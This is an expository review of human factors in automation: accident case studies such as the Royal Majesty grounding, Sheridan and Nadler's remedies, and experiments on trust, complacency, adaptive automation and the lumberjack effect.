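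An accident at a British chemical plant shows that design alone can cause a failure when every component works. The programmers were told to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all its controls unchanged after any fault. The computer received a warning of low oil in a gearbox just after catalyst had been added to the reactor, when it had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. It kept the flow at that low rate, and the reactor overheated.

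The four categories are a useful checklist, but assigning accidents to them is one author's judgement, and the official findings suggest the assignments are incomplete. The table lists one cause for Nagoya, although the Japanese commission criticised both design and training. It lists two for the *Royal Majesty*, but the NTSB's probable cause touches on all four categories, since it includes the cruise line's failure to ensure its officers were adequately trained.

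The remedies come from a 2002 book by Sheridan. He and Nadler present them as the usual wisdom of the human factors profession, in order of effectiveness:

1. Design to prevent error. Give immediate and clear feedback, show which parts of the system are working, and limit the harm an error can do. Designs should also fit local habits: in Europe, people expect to flip a light switch down to turn it on.
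2. Train operators. Teach them accurate mental models and let them practise unfamiliar emergencies on simulators. People tend to catch errors in their actions but not in their thinking.
3. Restrict opportunities for error, for instance by putting key locks on critical controls that people seldom need. The drawback is that a lock also gets in the way during a crisis.
4. Install alarms and warnings, but sparingly, because people learn to ignore them when there are too many.
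5. Consider which behaviour is acceptable and which errors are likely, and build systems that tolerate human variability.

Sheridan and Nadler rank these remedies only loosely. They put warnings fourth but call them "probably the least effective means" of achieving safety, and the fifth item is more an approach to design than a separate remedy. They also did not derive the ranking from their 38 cases.

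The *Royal Majesty* accident only partly supports Sheridan and Nadler's preference for design over warnings. The NTSB concluded that an alarm that kept sounding until someone silenced it would have alerted the officers soon after they left Bermuda. Sheridan and Nadler themselves approve of autopilot alerts that pilots have to cancel. Their low opinion of warnings is easier to defend where there are too many, as at Three Mile Island, where hundreds of alarms lit up in no logical order. Most of the NTSB's other proposals in the *Royal Majesty* case do support putting design first. It wanted bridge systems to compare positions from independent receivers, and engineers to work through how each component could fail and what would happen next.

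### What accident reports cannot show

An accident report can establish that a sequence of events is possible, which is valuable when the sequence seems unlikely, such as a fault silencing the alarm that should detect it. It cannot show how often such things happen, because investigators start work only after something has gone wrong, and nobody counted the voyages on which an officer noticed "DR" on the screen and dealt with it.

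Sheridan and Nadler give failure rates for some hardware but not for mode errors. They report that Concorde's tyres burst or deflated about once in 3,000 flights, compared with once in 100,000 for the Airbus A340. For mistakes in programming the pumps that let hospital patients give themselves painkillers, they cite an estimate of 65 to 650 deaths. That is a tenfold range, and it can't be converted to a rate because there is no figure for the number of treatments.

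Percentages of accidents do not solve this problem. Sheridan and Nadler quote the sociologist Charles Perrow's figure that 60 to 80 per cent of accidents are attributed to human error. The NTSB cites research on 100 marine casualties in which inadequate knowledge of equipment contributed to 35 per cent and poor human factors design to a third. We cannot work out from either figure whether automated ships run aground more or less often than others. The 38 events are even less suitable for percentages, because they include the Concorde crash of 2000, in which automation played no part, according to the report, and a BMW dashboard that motoring journalists mocked.

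Investigators also know the outcome when they judge what the crew did. Sheridan and Nadler list hindsight bias as a common error of judgement. After an event, people remember having been more confident than they were that it would happen. The NTSB concluded that the unexpected lights, the missing buoy and the discoloured water should have outweighed the display on the bridge. These signs look decisive when listed together, but the second officer saw them one at a time, beside a map that showed the ship on course. Hindsight bias is less likely to have affected the criticism that the officers did not compare GPS with a second source, because using two sources was good seamanship long before the ship left Bermuda.

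### Blame and safety culture

Sheridan and Nadler describe a "blame game" in American air traffic control, where every infraction leads to a search for the person responsible, who is then penalised. Controllers therefore avoid drawing attention to their own or their colleagues' errors, and managers hear about only some of them. Sheridan and Nadler prefer a safety culture in which an organisation accepts that errors will happen and encourages staff to report them and suggest improvements.

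Punishing a nurse after an accident with a painkiller pump does not make the pump easier for the next nurse to program. In February 2000 a healthy woman who had just given birth died after a pump gave her four times the lethal dose of morphine. Nurses had long reported that these pumps were difficult to program, and a research institute had issued an alert about them. The litigation nevertheless focused on the nurse and the hospital rather than the manufacturer.

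Blame had more severe consequences after two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, killing 71 people. The Swiss controller had told one aircraft to descend while its collision-avoidance system, TCAS, was signaling it to climb. He was working alone on two radars, the main radar system was out for maintenance, and TCAS does not send its instructions to controllers. German controllers saw the danger but could not reach him because his telephone was out of order. A man whose wife and children had died in the crash later murdered the Swiss controller, and eight employees of the Swiss navigation service faced manslaughter charges.

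Sheridan and Nadler's evidence that a safety culture works is weaker than their case against blame. They credit the statistician W. Edwards Deming's teaching on open communication about errors with helping Japanese industry become a global model, though much else was changing in Japan at the time. Their evidence that juries almost always cleared doctors who openly admitted their errors is only one malpractice lawyer's recollection.

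A safety culture also needs limits on what it forgives. An organisation can forgive an officer for overlooking two small letters on a screen, but it is harder to forgive the second officer of the *Royal Majesty* for saying he had seen a buoy when he had not, because a safety culture depends on truthful reports. His false answer also deprived the captain of a chance to discover the error.

### Naive trust

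Sheridan and Nadler warn that supervisors can come to trust a computer out of awe, regarding it as a magical authority and attributing any surprising output to its superior wisdom. They illustrate the danger with W. W. Jacobs's horror story *The Monkey's Paw*, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener used as a metaphor in 1964. In the story, a couple acquire a talisman that grants wishes, and the husband asks for £200. Soon afterwards a man from their son's employer tells them that their son has died in an accident at work, and offers them £200 in sympathy.

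The story is about literalness: the husband received exactly what he asked for, with a consequence he had not thought to rule out. That fits Strasbourg and Cali well, since both aircraft followed an input that meant something different from what the pilot intended. It fits the *Royal Majesty* less well, because her officers depended on the GPS for ordinary reasons, such as its more than three years of reliable service, and not out of awe. Sheridan and Nadler also offer a less dramatic explanation for poor monitoring, which is that people with other things to do gain little from watching a machine that almost never fails. Experiments on complacency test that explanation more directly than accidents can.

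### Alienation

Sheridan's undated statement on automation lists other ways it can alienate workers, besides the deskilling, loss of control, misplaced trust and abandoned responsibility already mentioned. Workers may be separated from their task in space and time, have an erratic mental workload, have less contact with other people, come under centralised management, and lose their jobs or face the threat of losing them. They may also find the computer intimidatingly powerful, lack the technical knowledge to understand it, or feel unproductive or even enslaved.

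Sheridan gives no data on how common any of these are, and the list mixes causes with effects. Not being able to understand a computer, for example, could be the reason someone finds it intimidating. Parts of the list match what investigators found on the *Royal Majesty*. The NTSB wrote that automation had reduced the watch officer to passive monitoring. STN Atlas had warned in its instructions that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that never went wrong. It suggested automating the supervision next, which would leave the navigator with even less to do and raise Bainbridge's question of who notices when the automatic supervisor fails.

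Unemployment, isolation and a sense of uselessness are much less likely to appear in an accident report, because they can make a working life worse without causing a crash. Sheridan thought researchers would have to observe what people actually do over a whole day, not just what they say they do at work. He added that the observation would have to protect people's anonymity or be otherwise ethically defensible. He also wanted researchers to measure the benefits and drawbacks of automation by what individuals value as well as in money.

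## Experiments: trust, monitoring and adaptive automation

Sheridan and Parasuraman cite experiments on how people decide whether to use automation, how well they check it, and whether a machine can estimate its operator's workload. Accident investigators start from failures that nobody caught in time, but experimenters choose when the automation fails, so they can count the failures people catch as well as those they miss.

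### Trust and self-confidence

In the early 1990s John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, either by hand or through automatic controllers. They introduced faults and tracked how the operators' trust changed. From the results they proposed that operators compare their trust in the controllers with their confidence in running the plant themselves, and use the automation when their trust is greater.

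*Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) reports that operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. When disturbances impaired manual control, however, very few switched to automatic, even when staying in manual led to a catastrophic failure. The model can explain this if their self-confidence stayed high despite their poor control of the plant. But operators who were simply reluctant to hand over a plant in trouble would have behaved the same way, so the behaviour alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

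Muir and Moray found in 1996 that operators used automation they trusted and rejected automation they distrusted, and that the more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. They also concluded that trust rests at first on faith, then on dependability and finally on predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) followed the same procedure with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, but found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust.

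Checking a trusted machine less is sensible if the machine deserves the trust. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* therefore considers calibration, which is how well trust matches what the automation can do. Too much trust can lead to misuse, where people rely on the automation when they should not, and too little can lead to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes better automation from worse. Someone who trusts a 70 per cent accurate alarm almost as much as a 90 per cent accurate one has poor resolution. Trust has specificity if it attaches to particular functions or modes. For example, a pilot might trust an autopilot to hold a height but not to land.

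Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested the weighing of trust against confidence with 80 students. The students judged from the length of bars in a picture whether a product was faulty, and half the products were. They worked first alone and then with an aid that recommended "Sort out" or "Pass". Wiczorek and Meyer measured how well a person or aid could tell faulty products from sound ones with a standard index of sensitivity:

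d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a normal curve. The better aid was right 90 per cent of the time, with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, so its d′ was 1.28 + 1.28, or about 2.6. The worse aid was right 70 per cent of the time and had a d′ of 1.05. Wiczorek and Meyer adjusted the pictures so that an unaided person would be right about 80 per cent of the time, between the two aids.

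Students relied too little on the better aid, and they were about as confident in their own judgement as they were trusting of the aid. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right increased both their trust in that aid and their joint performance with it. But they also used the worse aid, even with feedback. Across the experiment, reliance rose with trust, while self-confidence had no effect on reliance. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treated the aid as a teammate whose opinion should count for something, rather than comparing their trust in it with their confidence in themselves.

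That strategy is less foolish than the word "misuse" implies. If the worse aid's errors were independent of the student's own, a student could in principle have improved from 80 per cent correct to about 83 per cent by giving its advice a little weight. The evidence against the original model is also limited, because each of the four groups had only 20 people and the study measured confidence with a single five-point question.

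### Complacency

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known experiments on monitoring. Forty people took part in two experiments on a simple flight simulator. In the main task, they kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the gauges for malfunctions. The routine's reliability either stayed constant or alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people using the routine with constant reliability were much worse than the others at catching the malfunctions it missed.

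*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) appears to be an early report of the same work and describes the method in more detail. The participants were 24 adults, who worked for four half-hour sessions. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The routine caught 14 of them at high reliability and nine at low reliability, leaving the rest to the person. In the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the routine off.

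When reliability alternated, people soon caught more than 80 per cent of the malfunctions that the automated routine missed. When reliability was constant, they caught far fewer, and they did not fully catch up with the other group even after the routine stopped working. The two groups had done equally well under manual control, so the pattern of reliability probably caused the difference. Surprisingly, the level of reliability made no significant difference within the constant group, where people whose routine missed seven malfunctions in every block were no more watchful than those whose routine missed two.

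The explanation offered was "premature cognitive commitment", the psychologist Ellen Langer's term for a mindset that forms when a person first meets something and hardens if that thing keeps behaving the same way. Another possible reason is that people with the worse routine did not know how bad it was. When a participant missed a malfunction, the gauge reset itself after ten seconds and nothing else happened.

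The name "complacency" also implies a fault in the operator. NASA's incident-reporting system defined it partly by "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". The participants knew the routine was imperfect and that they had to supervise it, but the experimenters had also told them to focus on the other two tasks, so some of the missed malfunctions may simply reflect how they divided their attention.

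Competition for attention seems to be essential, because people caught malfunctions very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Bainbridge described a different problem, in which people with nothing else to do stop noticing events that hardly ever happen, whereas these participants saw many events in an hour.

These findings don't justify making automation erratic. Automation with alternating reliability averaged about 72 per cent, so a person who caught 80 per cent of what it missed would bring the total to about 94 per cent. Automation with a steady reliability of 87.5 per cent would reach the same total if the person caught only 55 per cent of what it missed.

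Air traffic controllers showed a similar weakness in a more realistic task. In simulations with experienced controllers, a conflict aid of the kind Metzger and Parasuraman tested improved performance and reduced mental workload while it worked properly. When the aid was imperfect, controllers detected one particular conflict better without it. Eye-movement recordings, which Metzger and Parasuraman used in 2001, can help determine whether a controller who missed a conflict never looked at the two aircraft or looked without registering the danger, which a count of missed conflicts doesn't show.

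### What simulators leave out

Even the better routine in the complacency experiments failed twelve times an hour, whereas the GPS receiver on the *Royal Majesty* had worked well for years. Parasuraman and his co-authors expected complacency to matter with automation that is 99 per cent reliable or better, but this was an extrapolation from these experiments.

Rare failures are hard to study because participants expect another failure after the first, so each can be surprised only once. Suppose that 80 per cent of people catch a single failure under one design and 50 per cent under another. An experimenter would need nearly 40 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting even that large a difference. It is much harder to recruit that many licensed reactor operators than that many students.

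Simulator experiments are also short and have much lower stakes than real work. People cannot develop the habits of a ten-year career in two hours with an unfamiliar routine. The students in Wiczorek and Meyer's study competed for lottery prizes of about $28, whereas a pilot who misses a warning may die. These differences could bias the results in either direction, since fear might make professionals more careful and long success might make them less so.

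### Who should change the level of automation?

Adaptive automation is meant to keep people involved by returning work to them when they have capacity and taking it away when they are overloaded. The 1992 report also describes an early test of switching between manual and automated control. Three groups of six people each had one of the three flight tasks automated for ten minutes, with ten minutes of fully manual control before and after. A fourth group had no automation. Automating one task helped people with tracking and with monitoring the gauges, although the benefit shrank with practice. Performance did not suffer when they returned to manual control.

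This is encouraging, but ten minutes is too short to test Bainbridge's worry about fading skills. The switches also followed a timetable, so the experiment did not show that a machine could choose the right moment to switch.

In 2003, Wilson and Russell recorded brain activity from six channels, along with eye, heart and breathing measures, while seven people performed a battery of flight-like tasks. A neural network used 43 features of these signals to judge in real time whether a person was at rest, on the easy version or on the hard one. It was right 85 per cent of the time for rest, 82 per cent for the easy version and 86 per cent for the hard one. *Operator Functional State Classification Using Multiple Psychophysiological Features in Air Traffic Control* describes a separate experiment with seven air traffic controllers, in which Wilson and Russell reached 84 to 88 per cent accuracy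 when they tested each of two ways of making the task harder on its own.

These are good results for recognising an operator's state, which an adaptive system must do first, but they don't show that acting on the judgement helps. A system that judged the operator once a minute and was wrong 15 per cent of the time would make about nine mistakes an hour, and some of them would give a busy person more work. Seven people are also too few to show how well the method would work for operators in general.

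The alternative is to let the operator decide, which researchers call adaptable automation. Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues tested this in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (2005), using Playbook, an interface named after a sports team's book of rehearsed moves. One person supervised up to eight simulated robots trying to capture an opponent's flag. The person could steer robots from point to point or call a "play", such as patrolling a border, and leave the details to the robots.

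In the first of three experiments, Playbook raised the success rate and shortened missions when the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence. In the second, people did best when they could use both plays and manual steering, though this slightly increased their workload. The third compared eight interfaces that differed in how much a single command could cover and how many robots it could address. Flexible interfaces were better with four robots but not with eight.

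A likely reason is that choosing how to delegate takes work. With the most flexible interface, the supervisor had to choose between steering, a play and a larger "super-play", then pick the robots before giving the order. This is a weakness of adaptable automation, because people have the least time to delegate when they most need to.

Later studies of adaptive automation have had mixed results. *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues, 2023) narrowed about 7,600 publications to 14 empirical articles, mostly about cars and aircraft. In one, Sauer and colleagues found that overall performance was better when the machine set the level of automation, while people who set it themselves reported lower workload, more trust and better awareness of the situation. But Park and colleagues, who measured workload both objectively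 and by asking people, found it was lower when the machine set the level. Other studies found no significant difference in performance between adaptive and non-adaptive systems.

Some of this conflict is about terminology. Saghafian and colleagues found that researchers use "adaptive", "adaptable", "implicit" and "explicit" inconsistently, so two articles may give the same name to different arrangements. Their review groups findings by theme without pooling the numbers, so it does not estimate the size of any benefit. Two of its observations are still useful to designers. Operators who control the level of automation tend to change it as little as possible and may never learn what the system can do, and systems that change the level too often disrupt their operators.

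### Does more automation make failures worse?

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined data from 18 experiments and compared the systems by degree of automation, which combines level and stage. More automation was associated with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with worse performance when the automation failed. They called this the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls.

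The trade-off matters for Sheridan and Nadler's advice to leave the level of automation to the designer. If it holds everywhere, raising the degree of automation makes operation smoother but recovery from failures worse, so the designer should want to know how often the automation will fail.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the predicted trade-off with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues, three of them from the four-person team behind the meta-analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They accept that the degree of automation had no effect in the simulator but deny that this was a proper test. Their objection has merit, because the trade-off is between a gain in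 routine work and a loss when automation fails. If more automation brought no routine gain, the experiment could not test that trade-off.

The reply protects the lumberjack effect from refutation but doesn't help control room designers, who want to know whether the degree of automation will predict how crews perform. In the most realistic of these tests, it did not. Elsewhere, Jamieson and Skraaning go further and argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers should build principles from studies of complex systems instead of deducing predictions for them. One null result is too little to establish that, but it is enough to leave open whether the lumberjack effect applies to expert crews. The effect is still a reasonable warning for simple tasks.

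Studies of cars that steer and brake for themselves while the driver supervises also disagree. Vasta and Biondi (2025) report in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some studies found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some studies also recorded many more glances away from the road.

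Schrills and Franke expect the older findings to carry over to AI. A neural network that runs a building's heating makes it harder to know when a heater will come on, but operators had that difficulty with earlier controllers too. On this view, AI worsens miscalibrated trust, poor awareness and lost skill but doesn't change the nature of these problems. The argument rests on similarity, so it is stronger for an AI system that gives a yes-or-no recommendation, much like Wiczorek and Meyer's aid, than for one that plans and carries out a long task.

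### Research directions

Sheridan wanted better ways to infer operators' mental models. Researchers have made more progress on showing operators what the automation is doing, which leaves them less to guess. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that such transparency helped when automation controlled individual components of a plant. They failed to replicate the benefit for automation that took over the steps of a procedure. A better display may correct an operator's mental model, but it does not show researchers what that model was, so they still largely lack the methods Sheridan wanted.

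Engineers also need models of human performance that they can run before a system exists. *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* (Furukawa, 2005) describes one for the Playbook task. The model breaks the supervisor's work into small steps of recognising the situation, deciding and acting. Each step takes a random amount of time and uses up to five resources: vision, hearing, thought, movement and speech. Furukawa ran the model a thousand times for each interface, with four robots and with eight, and added up the workload over a simulated minute.

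The model's results largely matched the workload people had reported, but much of this agreement came from Furukawa's assumptions that supervisors would have to intervene more often with eight robots and would take longer to decide when they had more options. The model also greatly underestimated workload for interfaces that commanded all the robots at once, and it fitted better only after Furukawa changed the probability of intervening in those cases.

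An engineer could use such a model to discard a plainly overloaded design early. Before relying on it to choose between two reasonable designs, someone would have to fix its parameters, then check its predictions against people using an interface it had never been fitted to. No one has yet tested Schrills and Franke's model of linked control loops this way.
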